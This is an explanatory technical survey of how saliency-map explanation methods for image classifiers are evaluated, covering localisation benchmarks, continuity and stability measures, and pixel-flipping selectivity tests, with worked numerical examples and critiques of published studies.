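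For each of the 39,761 simple questions, which are about a single object, the benchmark provides a mask of that object and another of all the objects in the scene. Together, the masks distinguish relevance placed on the wrong objects from relevance placed on the surface. If a method marks every object equally and never marks the surface, then in a scene with five objects of the same size, all of its relevance lies inside the mask of all objects, but only a fifth lies inside the target's mask, because the method doesn't single out the object the question is about.

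The other 100,000 questions may involve counting, comparing or spatial relations, so it is less clear which objects matter. Arras and colleagues offer four masks for these questions because they see no unique way to define the relevant objects. For "How many objects are left of the grey cube?", one mask contains only the cube, and a second adds the objects to be counted. A third contains every object that any step of the question selects, and a fourth contains all the objects in the scene but not the floor. If nothing stands to the left of the cube, part of the evidence is the empty floor there, which none of the masks includes.

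Arras and colleagues tested ten methods on a relation network, which is designed to answer questions about how objects relate to one another, and report that some findings contradict earlier comparisons on photographs. The difference in task may explain this. They argue that an ordinary image classifier detects the same features whatever category we ask about, and that only its last layer weighs them differently. Similar maps for different categories may therefore be partly faithful to the classifier. In the relation network, the question influences the processing much earlier.

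This is also an objection to grids, which penalise maps that stay the same from one category to the next. The objection is weaker than it looks, because the last layer's weights are part of what a map for one category should explain. It does not apply to DiFull, where the other cells do not influence the score.

As with the rule for combining colour channels, Arras and colleagues used the settings that gave each method its highest score, and some methods had more settings to choose from. They considered up to 80 versions of SmoothGrad (four formulas, five noise levels and four sample sizes) and two of plain gradients. They also left out the questions for which Grad-CAM returned a map of zeros. A user would have received no explanation in those cases, so Grad-CAM's score is better than its performance in use.

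### Shapes on unrelated backgrounds

The third construction is closer to ordinary classification. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) painted circles, squares and triangles onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Each shape is either filled or empty, which gives six categories, and its colour, size, angle and position are random. All six categories share the same backgrounds, and the test backgrounds do not appear in training. A tester could paint artificial lesions onto medical scans in the same way.

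Four networks reached about 99% accuracy on these pictures. As the background says nothing about the category, Domeniconi and colleagues conclude that the networks must rely on the shape, and that relevance on the background is "definitely an error". They compared each map $R$ with the mask $M$ of the shape by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(R,M)=\frac{\sum_i R_i M_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i R_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i M_i^2}}$$

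This score penalises maps that cover only part of the shape. A map that is uniform over a quarter of the shape and zero elsewhere has a similarity of 0.5, the same as a map that is uniform over the whole shape and an area of background three times as large.

The experiment used maps from ten methods to judge other quality measures rather than to rank the methods, so it cannot show whether the ranking would differ on photographs. The paper's own measure, ARCC, agreed best with the masks. ARCC combines three scores and rewards maps that highlight little of the image. Such maps are also likely to match small shapes well, so some of the agreement may come from the size of the shapes. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose body parts can be removed to test explanations, ARCC was no better than ROAD, one of the three scores it combines.

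### Using part of the shape

Good accuracy on these sets shows that the networks found enough evidence in the shape, but not that they used all of it. A network can tell a triangle from a square by a single corner, and even the designer of the picture does not know which corner it used. A map that faithfully highlights only that corner gets a low cosine similarity because it omits the rest of the shape. The mass inside the shape, as on photographs, can be equally high whether the map highlights the part the network used or a different part.

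A network can detect that a circle is empty only from the pixels inside it, which show the background. If the mask covers only the outline, relevance on those pixels counts as an error even though the network needs them.

A dataset designer can narrow the relevant region further by choosing which feature determines the category. Arras and colleagues mention an earlier dataset of artificial flowers in which the colour of the petals or the stem determined the category. This locates the evidence more precisely, though a network still does not have to use every petal.

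### A background that helps without carrying information

A background can affect a classifier's decision even if it is unrelated to the category. Suppose the category $y$ is +1 or −1, and a random disturbance $n$, such as the brightness of the whole picture, is also +1 or −1. The two are independent. The object's pixel records both, and the background's pixel records only the disturbance:

$$x_1=y+n,\qquad x_2=n,\qquad f(x)=x_1-x_2=y$$

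The classifier subtracts the background $x_2$ from the object $x_1$ and is always right. With $x_1$ alone, its accuracy could not exceed 75%, because $x_1$ is 0 in half of all cases and the classifier would then have to guess. With $x_2$ alone, it would be right half the time. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable, and Haufe, Wilming and colleagues have drawn attention to the problems such variables cause for saliency methods.

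The derivatives of $f$ are 1 and −1, so gradient × input gives the object a relevance of $x_1$ and the background a relevance of $-x_2$.

| Category $y$ | Disturbance $n$ | Object $x_1$ | Background $x_2$ | Output | Relevance of object | Relevance of background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | +1 | 2 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

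In the second and third rows, all the relevance is on the background. If we take absolute values, mass inside is 2/3 in the first and last rows and 0 in the others, so the average is 1/3. A tester who knows that the background is unrelated to the category would call this a bad map.

But the classifier does depend on the background. If we give the picture in the second row the background of the first, the input becomes $(0, 1)$ and the output changes from +1 to −1. A map with all its relevance on the object would get a perfect localisation score but would not show this dependence. So relevance on an uninformative background is not always an error, even when the classifier makes no mistakes, as here. Such relevance correctly describes what the classifier computes, but it misleads a reader who takes it to mean that the background differs between the categories.

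Something like this could easily happen in the constructed sets. To detect a shape's outline, a network has to compare pixels just inside it with pixels just outside. In CLEVR-XAI, where the direction of the light varies, a network might judge an object's colour partly by how bright the floor is. For painted shapes, the designer can test for the effect by placing the same shape on many backgrounds and recording the output. If the output hardly changes, the background had little influence, and a map that assigns it much relevance is wrong after all. Grids largely avoid the problem, because each photograph's background is in the same cell as its object, so relevance on the background counts as correct.

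### From constructed images to photographs

A method that fails on a constructed test will also fail on photographs if the cause of the failure is still present. Grad-CAM fails on DiFull because it averages gradients across positions, and those gradients differ because Rao and colleagues separated the grid cells. In a network such as ResNet18, which averages its last features over the whole image before classifying, the gradient at that layer is the same at every position, so the averaging does no harm. The flaw would matter in a network that uses a fixed part of the image, such as one trained to read a gauge in the same corner of every frame.

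Method rankings transfer less reliably, even between grid tests. LRP matched Grad-CAM on ImageNet with ResNet-18 but scored 0.22 lower on indoor scenes with VGG16. The networks in all these tests were mostly convolutional, and Rao and colleagues left vision transformers for later work. The shapes are further from everyday use and, as Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge, lack the variety of natural scenes.

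Grid tests use real photographs and the networks that people use, so a score near chance is a good reason not to trust a method's maps to tell categories apart. But a map can get a full score on a cell containing a boat whether it highlights the hull or the water, so the score can't show which of them the classifier used to recognise the boat.

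## Explanation continuity

In their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues define explanation continuity as the requirement that two nearly equivalent inputs get nearly equivalent explanations. If two photographs of a boat differ only by a little camera noise, for example, their saliency maps should be almost the same. Because the test compares one map with another, it does not require knowing where the evidence in a picture lies, unlike localisation tests.

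The tutorial assumes that the model's output $f(x)$ is itself continuous, so that it does not jump between the two inputs. It then measures continuity, or the lack of it, by the largest value of a ratio over all pairs of different inputs:

$$\max_{x\neq x'}\frac{\lVert R(x)-R(x')\rVert_1}{\lVert x-x'\rVert_2}$$

The numerator sums the absolute change in relevance over all pixels. The denominator is the Euclidean distance between the two images. A low maximum ratio means the map never changes much faster than the image. If the map jumps somewhere, the ratio has no upper limit, because two images on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close together.

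### The larger of two numbers

Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ for two non-negative inputs, written as a two-layer ReLU network. Three inner units $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ feed the output unit with equal weights:

$$f(x)=\max\Big(0,\;\frac{h_1+h_2+h_3}{2}\Big),\qquad h_1=\max(0,x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\max(0,x_1+x_2)$$

When $x_1$ is the larger input, the three inner units have the values $x_1-x_2$, 0 and $x_1+x_2$, and half of their sum is $x_1$. The output changes continuously when the inputs swap order, but its derivatives jump, because the derivative is 1 for the larger input and 0 for the smaller one. Gradient × input therefore attributes the whole output to the larger input. Between the points $(1.01, 1)$ and $(1, 1.01)$, its map jumps from $(1.01, 0)$ to $(0, 1.01)$. This is a total change of 2.02 over a distance of 0.0141, a ratio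 of about 143.

Deep Taylor LRP passes the output back through the inner units. The first receives $(x_1-x_2)/2$ and the third receives $(x_1+x_2)/2$. Only $x_1$ has a positive weight into the first unit, so it takes that unit's whole share. The third unit splits its share in proportion to the inputs, $x_1/2$ and $x_2/2$. For $x_1 > x_2$ the map is therefore

$$R(x)=\Big(x_1-\frac{x_2}{2},\;\frac{x_2}{2}\Big)$$

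Between the same two points, this map changes from $(0.51, 0.50)$ to $(0.50, 0.51)$, giving a ratio of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. No other pair of points gives a higher ratio. While $x_1 > x_2$, the map's total change is at most the sum of the absolute changes in the two inputs, which is at most $\sqrt2$ times the distance between the points. The formula for $x_2 > x_1$ mirrors this one and agrees with it where the inputs are equal, so the map has no jump there.

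The table compares the points $(1+\varepsilon, 1)$ and $(1, 1+\varepsilon)$ as the gap $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

| Gap $\varepsilon$ | Sensitivity analysis | Gradient × input | Deep Taylor LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.1 | 15.6 | 1.41 |
| 0.01 | 141 | 143 | 1.41 |
| 0.001 | 1,414 | 1,416 | 1.41 |

The Shapley–Shubik method gives the LRP map some independent support here, because it produces the same result. Input $x_1$ adds $x_1$ if it is switched on first and $x_1 - x_2$ if it is switched on second, for an average of $x_1 - x_2/2$. But the agreement depends on how the network is built. If the same function is written as $\max(0, x_1-x_2)+\max(0, x_2)$, the LRP map becomes $(x_1-x_2,\; x_2)$ for $x_1 > x_2$. This map is also continuous, with a ratio of at most $\sqrt5$, but at $(1.01, 1)$ it gives 0.01 to the larger input and 1.00 to the smaller one.

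Some LRP rules are also discontinuous. Many image classifiers contain max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest value in a small patch. The rule in the original LRP paper assigns all the relevance to that value, which causes the same jump as in gradient × input. Montavon and colleagues recommend dividing the relevance in proportion to the values instead. When a max-pooling layer receives 1.01 and 1 and passes on 1.01, the first rule gives $(1.01, 0)$ and the second about $(0.51, 0.50)$.

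A deep ReLU network has many such switching points, which divide the input space into regions. The network is linear within each region, but its gradient can jump at any border between regions. Explanations from a method that uses the gradient directly can therefore jump at the same borders, even where the network's output barely changes.

### A digit that moves across the frame

The tutorial's second illustration uses a convolutional network trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. Montavon and colleagues moved a "2" from left to right across the frame and computed saliency maps as it moved. They added up the relevance in each quarter of the image and plotted the four totals next to the network's output. The output varied little, but the totals varied strongly for sensitivity analysis and gradient × input, and only deep Taylor LRP was reasonably continuous.

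As the digit moves from the left half of the frame to the right, its relevance should move with it. In this test, a good method therefore produces curves that fall gradually for the left quarters and rise gradually for the right ones.

Summing relevance over each quarter hides some of the variation, because the total stays the same when relevance jumps between pixels in the same quarter. Individual pixels can therefore jump even when the total is smooth, although a jump in a total does prove that the map jumped. The evidence against the two gradient methods is so far stronger than the evidence for LRP. The illustration also covers only one digit and one network.

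Moving a digit is not a small change by the ratio's measure of distance either. Suppose a vertical stroke consists of 20 white pixels on black, each with value 1. Shifting it sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels, a distance of $\sqrt{40}$, or 6.3. Erasing it changes only 20, a distance of 4.5. A person would call the shifted image nearly equivalent to the original and the blank one completely different, but the blank one is closer by the formula. The experiment therefore tests the criterion as the tutorial words it, with "nearly equivalent" as people would judge it, rather than the published ratio.

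### Estimating the maximum

Nobody can search every pair of images for the largest ratio, and most pairs would be meaningless noise anyway. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, therefore look only at the neighbourhood of one image at a time. Their local Lipschitz estimate is

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon}\frac{\lVert R(x)-R(x')\rVert_2}{\lVert x-x'\rVert_2}$$

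Here both distances are straight-line distances. The search for the worst neighbour could compute up to 200 maps per image for most methods, and up to 40 for the slower LIME and SHAP. It can miss the worst neighbour, so the result is a lower bound, and probably a looser one for LIME and SHAP.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that on MNIST, the explanations from all the methods they tested changed considerably under minor perturbations, most of all those from LIME. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, they found an altered copy that people could hardly tell from the original. The network gave the two images probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307 for "bull mastiff", but their gradient maps were remarkably different. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola conclude that methods which perturb the input, such as LIME, tend to be less stable than gradient methods. The tutorial had singled out gradient methods as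 unstable, but it compared them only with LRP.

Part of LIME's instability may come from its random sampling rather than from the change in the image. Two runs on the same picture can give different maps. This difference does not shrink as the two images being compared get closer, so dividing it by the distance between them gives an ever larger ratio. A tester can avoid the problem by using the same random draws for both images.

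Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, drop the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the map within a radius $r$ of the image:

$$\text{Max-sensitivity}(x,r)=\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le r}\lVert R(x')-R(x)\rVert$$

Max-sensitivity within a radius $r$ is at most $r$ times the largest ratio within that radius. Yeh and colleagues prefer it because it is finite whenever the relevances are bounded, whereas the ratio can be unbounded for the gradients of a ReLU network. They estimate it by drawing random neighbours and keeping the largest change.

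The result depends on the radius. In the two-number example, the point $(1.01, 1)$ lies 0.007 from the line where the inputs are equal, so a radius of 0.005 does not reach the jump and a radius of 0.02 does.

| Radius | Gradient × input | Deep Taylor LRP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 0.02 | 1.44 | 0.023 |

Gradient × input is slightly more stable than LRP at the smaller radius and about 60 times less stable at the larger one.

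Sampling random neighbours also finds fewer jumps than a deliberate search. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a random step typically moves only about 1/388 of its length in any particular direction. If a jump lies close by in one direction, a handful of random draws will usually miss it, while a search may find it, as it did with the mastiff. Sampled max-sensitivity therefore describes the effect of ordinary noise better than it describes the worst case.

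Other tests do not use the maximum. The continuity test in the Quantus toolkit follows the moving-digit example by shifting the image sideways in steps and tracking the relevance in each patch and the model's output.

Nigri, Ziviani and colleagues (2020) applied the criterion to brain scans in *Explainable Deep CNNs for MRI-Based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*. They were dissatisfied with occlusion because hiding part of a healthy brain removes tissue, as the disease does. Their alternative, the Swap Test, copies a small cube from the patient's scan into the same place in a scan from the opposite group and records the network's probability of Alzheimer's. It repeats this for every cube and averages over several reference scans. According to the review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024), they measured continuity by slightly perturbing 50 scans and averaging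 the distance between the maps before and after, and the Swap Test did better than occlusion.

The Swap Test has a built-in advantage on this measure. Occlusion gives the network the whole perturbed scan except the hidden cube, whereas the Swap Test gives it only one perturbed cube at a time, inside an unchanged reference scan. Averaging over references also makes the map more stable. The Swap Test may therefore score better because less of the perturbation reaches the network, which is not evidence that its map is more accurate. A mean over 50 scans can also hide a rare large jump that a maximum would show.

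### Putting maps on the same scale

Every distance-based measure above depends on the scale of the map. If a method halves all its relevances, the picture looks the same and every pixel keeps its rank, but the numerator and the ratio both halve. In the example at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, dividing gradient × input by 101 would reduce its ratio to exactly that of deep Taylor LRP. A true jump would still make the ratio grow without limit as the points got closer, but any estimate from a limited number of images would improve.

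Gradient × input and deep Taylor LRP are comparable in that example because both maps sum to $f(x)$. Most other methods produce maps on different scales, so a tester has to normalise the maps before comparing them, for instance by dividing each by its total absolute relevance.

The choice of normalisation affects the measured continuity, and the common rescaling to a range from 0 to 1 can hide a change. Suppose a map has scores of 2, 4, 6 and 10, and a small change to the image raises only the 10, to 18. The rescaled map goes from $(0, 0.25, 0.5, 1)$ to $(0, 0.125, 0.25, 1)$. The last pixel stays at 1, although it is the only one whose original score changed, and the two middle pixels fall by half. Dividing by the total instead takes the map from $(0.09, 0.18, 0.27, 0.45)$ to $(0.07, 0.13, 0.20, 0.60)$, in which the last pixel changes the most.

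### Stable maps that explain nothing

A method that produces the same saliency map for every image and model is perfectly continuous. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that such a constant explanation gets the best possible max-sensitivity score. One example is a map that always highlights a blob in the centre of the picture.

Requiring the relevances to add up to $f(x)$ rules out a fixed map, but it still allows useless ones, such as a map that spreads $f(x)$ evenly over all the pixels. Such a map changes exactly as much as the output does. Deep Taylor LRP can produce one. Its first-layer rule for inputs that can be negative divides relevance according to the squared weights. All the first-layer weights in the max network are 1 or −1, so this rule gives each input half the output. The ratio never exceeds 1, which is better than the $\sqrt2$ of the standard rule. But for the input $(10, 1)$,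 the rule gives 5 to each, although setting the second input to zero would not change the output.

The usual reply is that continuity was never meant to be used alone, and the tutorial does pair it with selectivity. Yeh and colleagues pair max-sensitivity with infidelity. To compute infidelity, they alter the image, use the map to predict how much the output will change, and take the average squared error of that prediction. They then smooth the map to lower its sensitivity and check whether infidelity gets worse. Smoothing means averaging the maps of many noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does for gradients. The table shows some of their results, where lower is better for both measures.

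| Map | Max-sensitivity | After smoothing | Infidelity | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, MNIST | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| Gradient × input, CIFAR-10 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| Gradient × input, ImageNet | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients, ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Some instability is therefore noise that a method can remove without losing accuracy. Infidelity and max-sensitivity still rank maps differently. Yeh and colleagues also built a map to minimise infidelity when square patches of the image are removed. Of the maps they tested on ImageNet, it had by far the lowest infidelity (0.04) but the worst max-sensitivity (1.33).

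In the two-number example, smoothing adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both inputs and averages the gradient over many draws. The average for $x_1$ is the probability that $x_1$ is the larger input after the noise is added. This is about 0.53 at $(1.01, 1)$ and about 0.47 at $(1, 1.01)$, so the ratio falls from 141 for the plain gradient to about 8. Doubling the noise halves the ratio to about 4. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves more generally that SmoothGrad's ratio has an upper limit that rises with the size of the model's gradients and falls as the noise increases, regardless of the number of pixels.

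Too much smoothing blurs real differences between inputs. At $(1.1, 1)$, small changes to $x_2$ have no effect on the output, but with noise of 0.1 the smoothed gradient still gives $x_2$ a value of 0.24. As the noise grows without limit, the values for both inputs approach one half everywhere.

### When the model itself is unstable

A faithful map of an erratic model ought to be erratic as well. For maps that add up to the output, this follows from the definition. The change in the output equals the sum of the changes in relevance, which cannot exceed the sum of their absolute values:

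$$|f(x)-f(x')|=\Big|\sum_i\big(R_i(x)-R_i(x')\big)\Big|\le\lVert R(x)-R(x')\rVert_1$$

Dividing both sides by the distance between the images shows that the map's ratio is at least as large as the output's. A method can keep its map steadier than the model's output only if it drops the requirement that relevances add up to that output. This is why the tutorial has to assume a continuous $f$. Some of the tests by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did not meet that assumption, because they applied LIME and SHAP to random forests, whose output changes in steps.

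A jump in the saliency map can be correct even when the output is continuous. In the two-number example, the derivatives jump where the inputs are equal, and sensitivity analysis gives them accurately. Anyone who wants to know which input would affect the output if changed slightly needs these derivatives, even though they are discontinuous.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that what to require of an explanation depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model wants to trace its output exactly, including the effect of any background noise the model picked up. Someone who wants to learn about the subject, such as a disease, needs the features that the model uses consistently, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model. This second requirement is hard to reconcile with faithfulness to a single prediction, because the map would have to leave out things that affected that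 prediction.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that stability scores count the model's faults against the explanation method. When they added random noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel value of an image, the network misclassified about half of the copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%, although the copies still resembled the original. The saliency maps of the misclassified copies should differ from the original's, because the network is predicting a different class.

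Output similarity-based robustness (OSR) addresses this by comparing only images that the model treats alike. Two images count as similar if the distance between them is within a set limit and their scores for the predicted category differ by at most $\delta$. OSR is the average distance between the original image's saliency map and the maps of similar images. The method finds these images by training a small image generator for each original, which takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

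Kiourti and colleagues trained two networks on each of three datasets, one properly and one for only an epoch or two. The two CIFAR-10 networks had accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9%. An older sensitivity score, which compares an image's map with those of nearby training images, ranked the saliency methods differently for the two networks. It placed integrated gradients last for the well-trained CIFAR-10 network and fourth for the other. OSR ranked the methods the same way for both networks on every dataset.

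They take this consistency as a sign that OSR measures the method and not the model. But the OSR formula does not normalise the maps, so a method that always produces smaller numbers than another will tend to rank higher on every network, well trained or not. The ranking would therefore be just as consistent if it reflected only the scale of the maps.

A model can also reach similar outputs in different ways. The points $(1.01, 1)$ and $(1, 1.01)$ have the same output, 1.01, so they count as similar for any $\delta$. The output depends on a different input in each case, and OSR would still penalise gradient × input for showing that. Matching the outputs is an improvement because it removes pairs in which the prediction has changed, but it doesn't remove pairs like this one, where the model reaches the same prediction for different reasons.

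The study also casts some doubt on smoothing. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method by OSR but had the lowest fidelity. Fidelity measures how well the relevance of a set of pixels tracks the drop in output when those pixels are replaced. Yeh and colleagues, in contrast, found that smoothing improved faithfulness. The two studies used different networks, perturbations and formulas, any of which could explain the disagreement.

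### Semantic continuity

All the tests so far require similar images to have similar maps. Huang, Mezzi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Veil of Similarity*, propose a stronger condition, semantic continuity, under which the map should also change more when the meaning of the image changes more. They alter one property of a reference image in steps and compute the distance between each new map and the original. This distance should grow with every step, which they check using correlation coefficients, including two that use only the order of the values.

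The simplest test of explanation continuity uses a small network that distinguishes triangles from circles with 100% accuracy. In one series of 100 images, a triangle turns by one degree at a time; in another, the shape fades into the background; and in a third, a circle gradually becomes a triangle.

An order-based correlation has two advantages over the ratio. Halving all relevances does not change the correlation, so methods with different units can be compared. A method that always produces the same map is also not rewarded, since the distance from its first map is always zero.

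The rotation series has a flaw, though. An equilateral triangle looks the same after a turn of 120 degrees, so it differs most from the original at about 60 degrees and then becomes more similar again. If the triangle in the series is equilateral, even a perfect method's saliency map would start to return to its original form after 60 degrees, and the method would fail the test.

Huang and colleagues recognise a different limitation, that the network may not detect the change in meaning that a person sees. For harder tasks, they therefore use the network's confidence instead of the size of the alteration. When image generators gradually add glasses to a face, for example, the map should move further from the first map as the network's confidence that glasses are present increases. This links the map to the model, which addresses part of the objection about unstable models. But a map that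 spreads the confidence evenly over all pixels would pass perfectly if the series starts where the confidence is lowest, because its distance from the first map grows in step with the confidence.

They also describe an earlier study that compared Gaussian noise, rotation, translation and other perturbations under several distance measures. It concluded that a tester can easily bias a continuity test towards a desired result through the choice of perturbation and distance measure.

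### Stability across eight networks

In their benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues measured max-sensitivity on the same 1,000 photographs and eight networks as the localisation scores, sampling three perturbed copies of each image. The table gives the results for ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, alongside its pointing game scores. A random point scored 0.61 in the pointing game.

| Method | Max-sensitivity (lower is more stable) | Pointing game |
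|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.090 | 0.64 |
| Random masking | 0.186 | 0.73 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.699 | 0.85 |
| AttnLRP | 0.926 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.110 | 0.64 |
| LIME | 1.677 | 0.87 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.939 | 0.93 |
| Gradient × input | 3.291 | 0.64 |
| VarGrad | 16.413 | 0.76 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 17.176 | 0.49 |

Attention rollout is the most stable method, but it locates the object hardly more often than chance. It averages each layer's attention weights, which measure how much each image patch draws on every other patch, with the identity matrix, then multiplies the results across layers. The calculation doesn't use the class score, so the map is the same for every category. The map is also nearly flat. Attention rollout and random masking, the two most stable methods, had the lowest scores on the benchmark's sparseness measure for this network (0.126 and 0.023), which means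 they spread relevance most evenly and came closest to the constant map.

A saliency method can be both stable and good at localisation. On Swin-B, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows, Grad-CAM had a max-sensitivity of 0.204 and a pointing score of 1.00. On the convolutional network ResNet-50, SmoothGrad had a max-sensitivity of 0.242 and a pointing score of 0.97. Averaged over the eight networks, random masking ranked as the most stable of the eleven methods that run on all of them, but its lead was statistically significant only over LIME and GradientSHAP, a relative of integrated gradients.

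A few images account for the most extreme averages. Nishankar and colleagues repeated the test for Grad-CAM++ on 100 images with ViT-B/16 and got a mean of 18.1 but a median of only 2.0. One image scored 523, and for 12 others the method returned a constant map, which the test cannot score. They attribute this to the formula for the method's weights, whose denominator can come close to zero in a network where every patch attends to every other. On EfficientViT-B1, one image scoring about 23,000 raised the mean to 276, while the median was 0.71.

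The outlying scores of 523 and 23,000 are also too large to be plain distances between maps scaled as Nishankar and colleagues describe. They state that they rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 before scoring, and two such maps with 224 × 224 pixels can be at most 224 apart. The maps or the scores in the repeat test must have been scaled in some other way. If the same is true of the main test, some of the differences between methods in the table may reflect the size of the numbers each method produces.

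The score also depends on the software. In the repeat test, with a separate implementation, Grad-CAM's mean on ViT-B/16 was 0.27 instead of 1.94, which would have made it the third most stable method in the table instead of the seventh.

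## Explanation selectivity

Explanation selectivity is the second criterion in the tutorial by Montavon and colleagues. An explanation is selective if it assigns the most relevance to the features that most affect the model's output. Removing features tests whether a map is selective. If a map ranks a boat's sail highest, blanking out the sail should lower the score for "boat" more than blanking out another part of the same size.

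### Pixel-flipping step by step

The usual test of selectivity is pixel-flipping:

1. Record the model's output $f(x)$.
2. Find the remaining feature with the highest relevance.
3. Remove it, which in practice means replacing it with a placeholder such as black.
4. Repeat until no features are left, plot the recorded outputs and take the area under the curve.

A feature can be a pixel, a patch of pixels or a word in a text. A small area means the output fell quickly, so the map ranked the features that mattered at the top. Testers usually average the area over many images.

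Let $x^{(k)}$ be the input after the removal of the $k$ highest-ranked of its $d$ features. Dividing by the number of features and by the original output gives a normalised area:

$$\text{Area}=\frac{1}{d\,f(x)}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{f(x^{(k-1)})+f(x^{(k)})}{2}$$

Take $f = 4x_1+3x_2+2x_3+x_4$ with all four inputs at 1, and remove a feature by setting it to 0. The best map ranks the features from largest weight to smallest, and the worst ranks them in reverse.

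| Features removed | Output, right order | Output, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Normalised area** | **0.375** | **0.625** |

A random order averages 0.5 here, because the areas for every order and its reverse add up to 1. The best possible area depends on the model. For $f = 10x_1$, the best order gives 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 and an area of 0.125. An area of 0.375 is therefore poor for this function, though it is the best possible for another. For this reason, Arras and colleagues recommend using a random order and the best order that a brute-force search can find as reference points. With 49 patches there are about $6\times10^{62}$ orders, so in practice the search has to be approximate.

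Published definitions differ slightly. The tutorial records the output before each removal but not after the last, which gives 10, 6, 3 and 1, or an average of 0.5 after normalisation. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) records it after each removal, which gives 6, 3, 1 and 0, or an average of 0.25. The reverse order scores 0.25 more than the right order under both definitions and the formula above, so the choice does not affect comparisons. The tutorial's steps could also be read as recomputing the map after every removal, since $x$ changes. The usual practice is to rank the features once, so that the score measures the quality of a single map.

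Removing one pixel at a time from an image of 224 × 224 pixels would take 50,176 runs of the network. Testers save time by removing patches or by evaluating only some points on the curve. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) derives a bound for randomly chosen points. The bound implies that about 185 points are enough to estimate the area under the curve to within 0.1 with 95% probability, if the output lies between 0 and 1. If the curve also never rises, evenly spaced points do better, and 20 equal steps are enough to determine the area to within 0.025.

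### From photographs of places to handwritten digits

Bach and colleagues introduced pixel-flipping in 2015, in the same paper as LRP. Many of the same researchers then extended it from pixels to regions in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), which appeared in a journal in 2017. They measured the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop in output over the first $L$ removals:

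$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\big)\Big\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the average over all images. A larger AOPC is better. In the four-feature example, the drops in the right order are 0, 4, 7, 9 and 10, so the AOPC is 6, compared with 4 for the reverse order.

The test images included 5,040 photographs from MIT Places and 5,040 from SUN397, two collections of scenes. The researchers divided each image into regions of 9 × 9 pixels and replaced the regions one after another with random values. Each region covered 0.157% of the image, so 100 replacements altered less than 16% of it. The researchers compared the replacement orders given by LRP, sensitivity analysis and deconvolution with a random order, and LRP did best.

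The AOPC does not always rise as $L$ grows. *Convolutional Neural Network Interpretability with General Pattern Theory* (2021) reports that it peaked after 10 to 20 removals and then fell, and attributes the fall to less important pixels, removed late, whose small drops dilute the large early ones. But each term in the sum is the total drop since the start. Removing a pixel with no effect repeats the previous total, which raises the average or leaves it unchanged as long as the output has never risen. The average falls only if the output has partly recovered, so a fall is worth investigating. With outputs of 10, 4, 4 and 8, for example, the AOPC is 3 after one removal, 4 after two and 3.5 after three.

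The tutorial illustrates selectivity with the same MNIST network it used for the moving digit. At each step, Montavon and colleagues blackened the 4 × 4 patch with the highest relevance and recorded the output score. The score fell faster with deep Taylor LRP than with sensitivity analysis or gradient × input. They limit this conclusion to "this particular case", and results have differed in other cases. In *Deep interpretable architecture for plant diseases classification* (2019), deep Taylor had an AOPC of only 0.294, compared with 0.907 for the paper's own method.

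Black is a natural placeholder for MNIST because the digits are white on black, so blackening part of a stroke leaves a gap. But it puts sensitivity analysis at a disadvantage, because that method can give high relevance to a background pixel when turning it white would change the output. The pixel is already black, so setting it to black changes nothing.

### Only the order counts

Pixel-flipping uses a map's scores only to sort the features. In the four-feature example, the maps $(4, 3, 2, 1)$, $(100, 3, 2, 1)$ and $(1.03, 1.02, 1.01, 1.00)$ all have an area of 0.375, although the second puts 94% of the relevance on the first feature and the third spreads it almost evenly.

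Halving a map or adding a constant to every pixel does not change the result, so the test avoids the problems of scale that affect mass inside and max-sensitivity. But a good area does not show that the map gives each region the right share of the evidence, which matters to a user who concludes from it that "most of the evidence was in the sail". Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed, does test the sizes of the scores.

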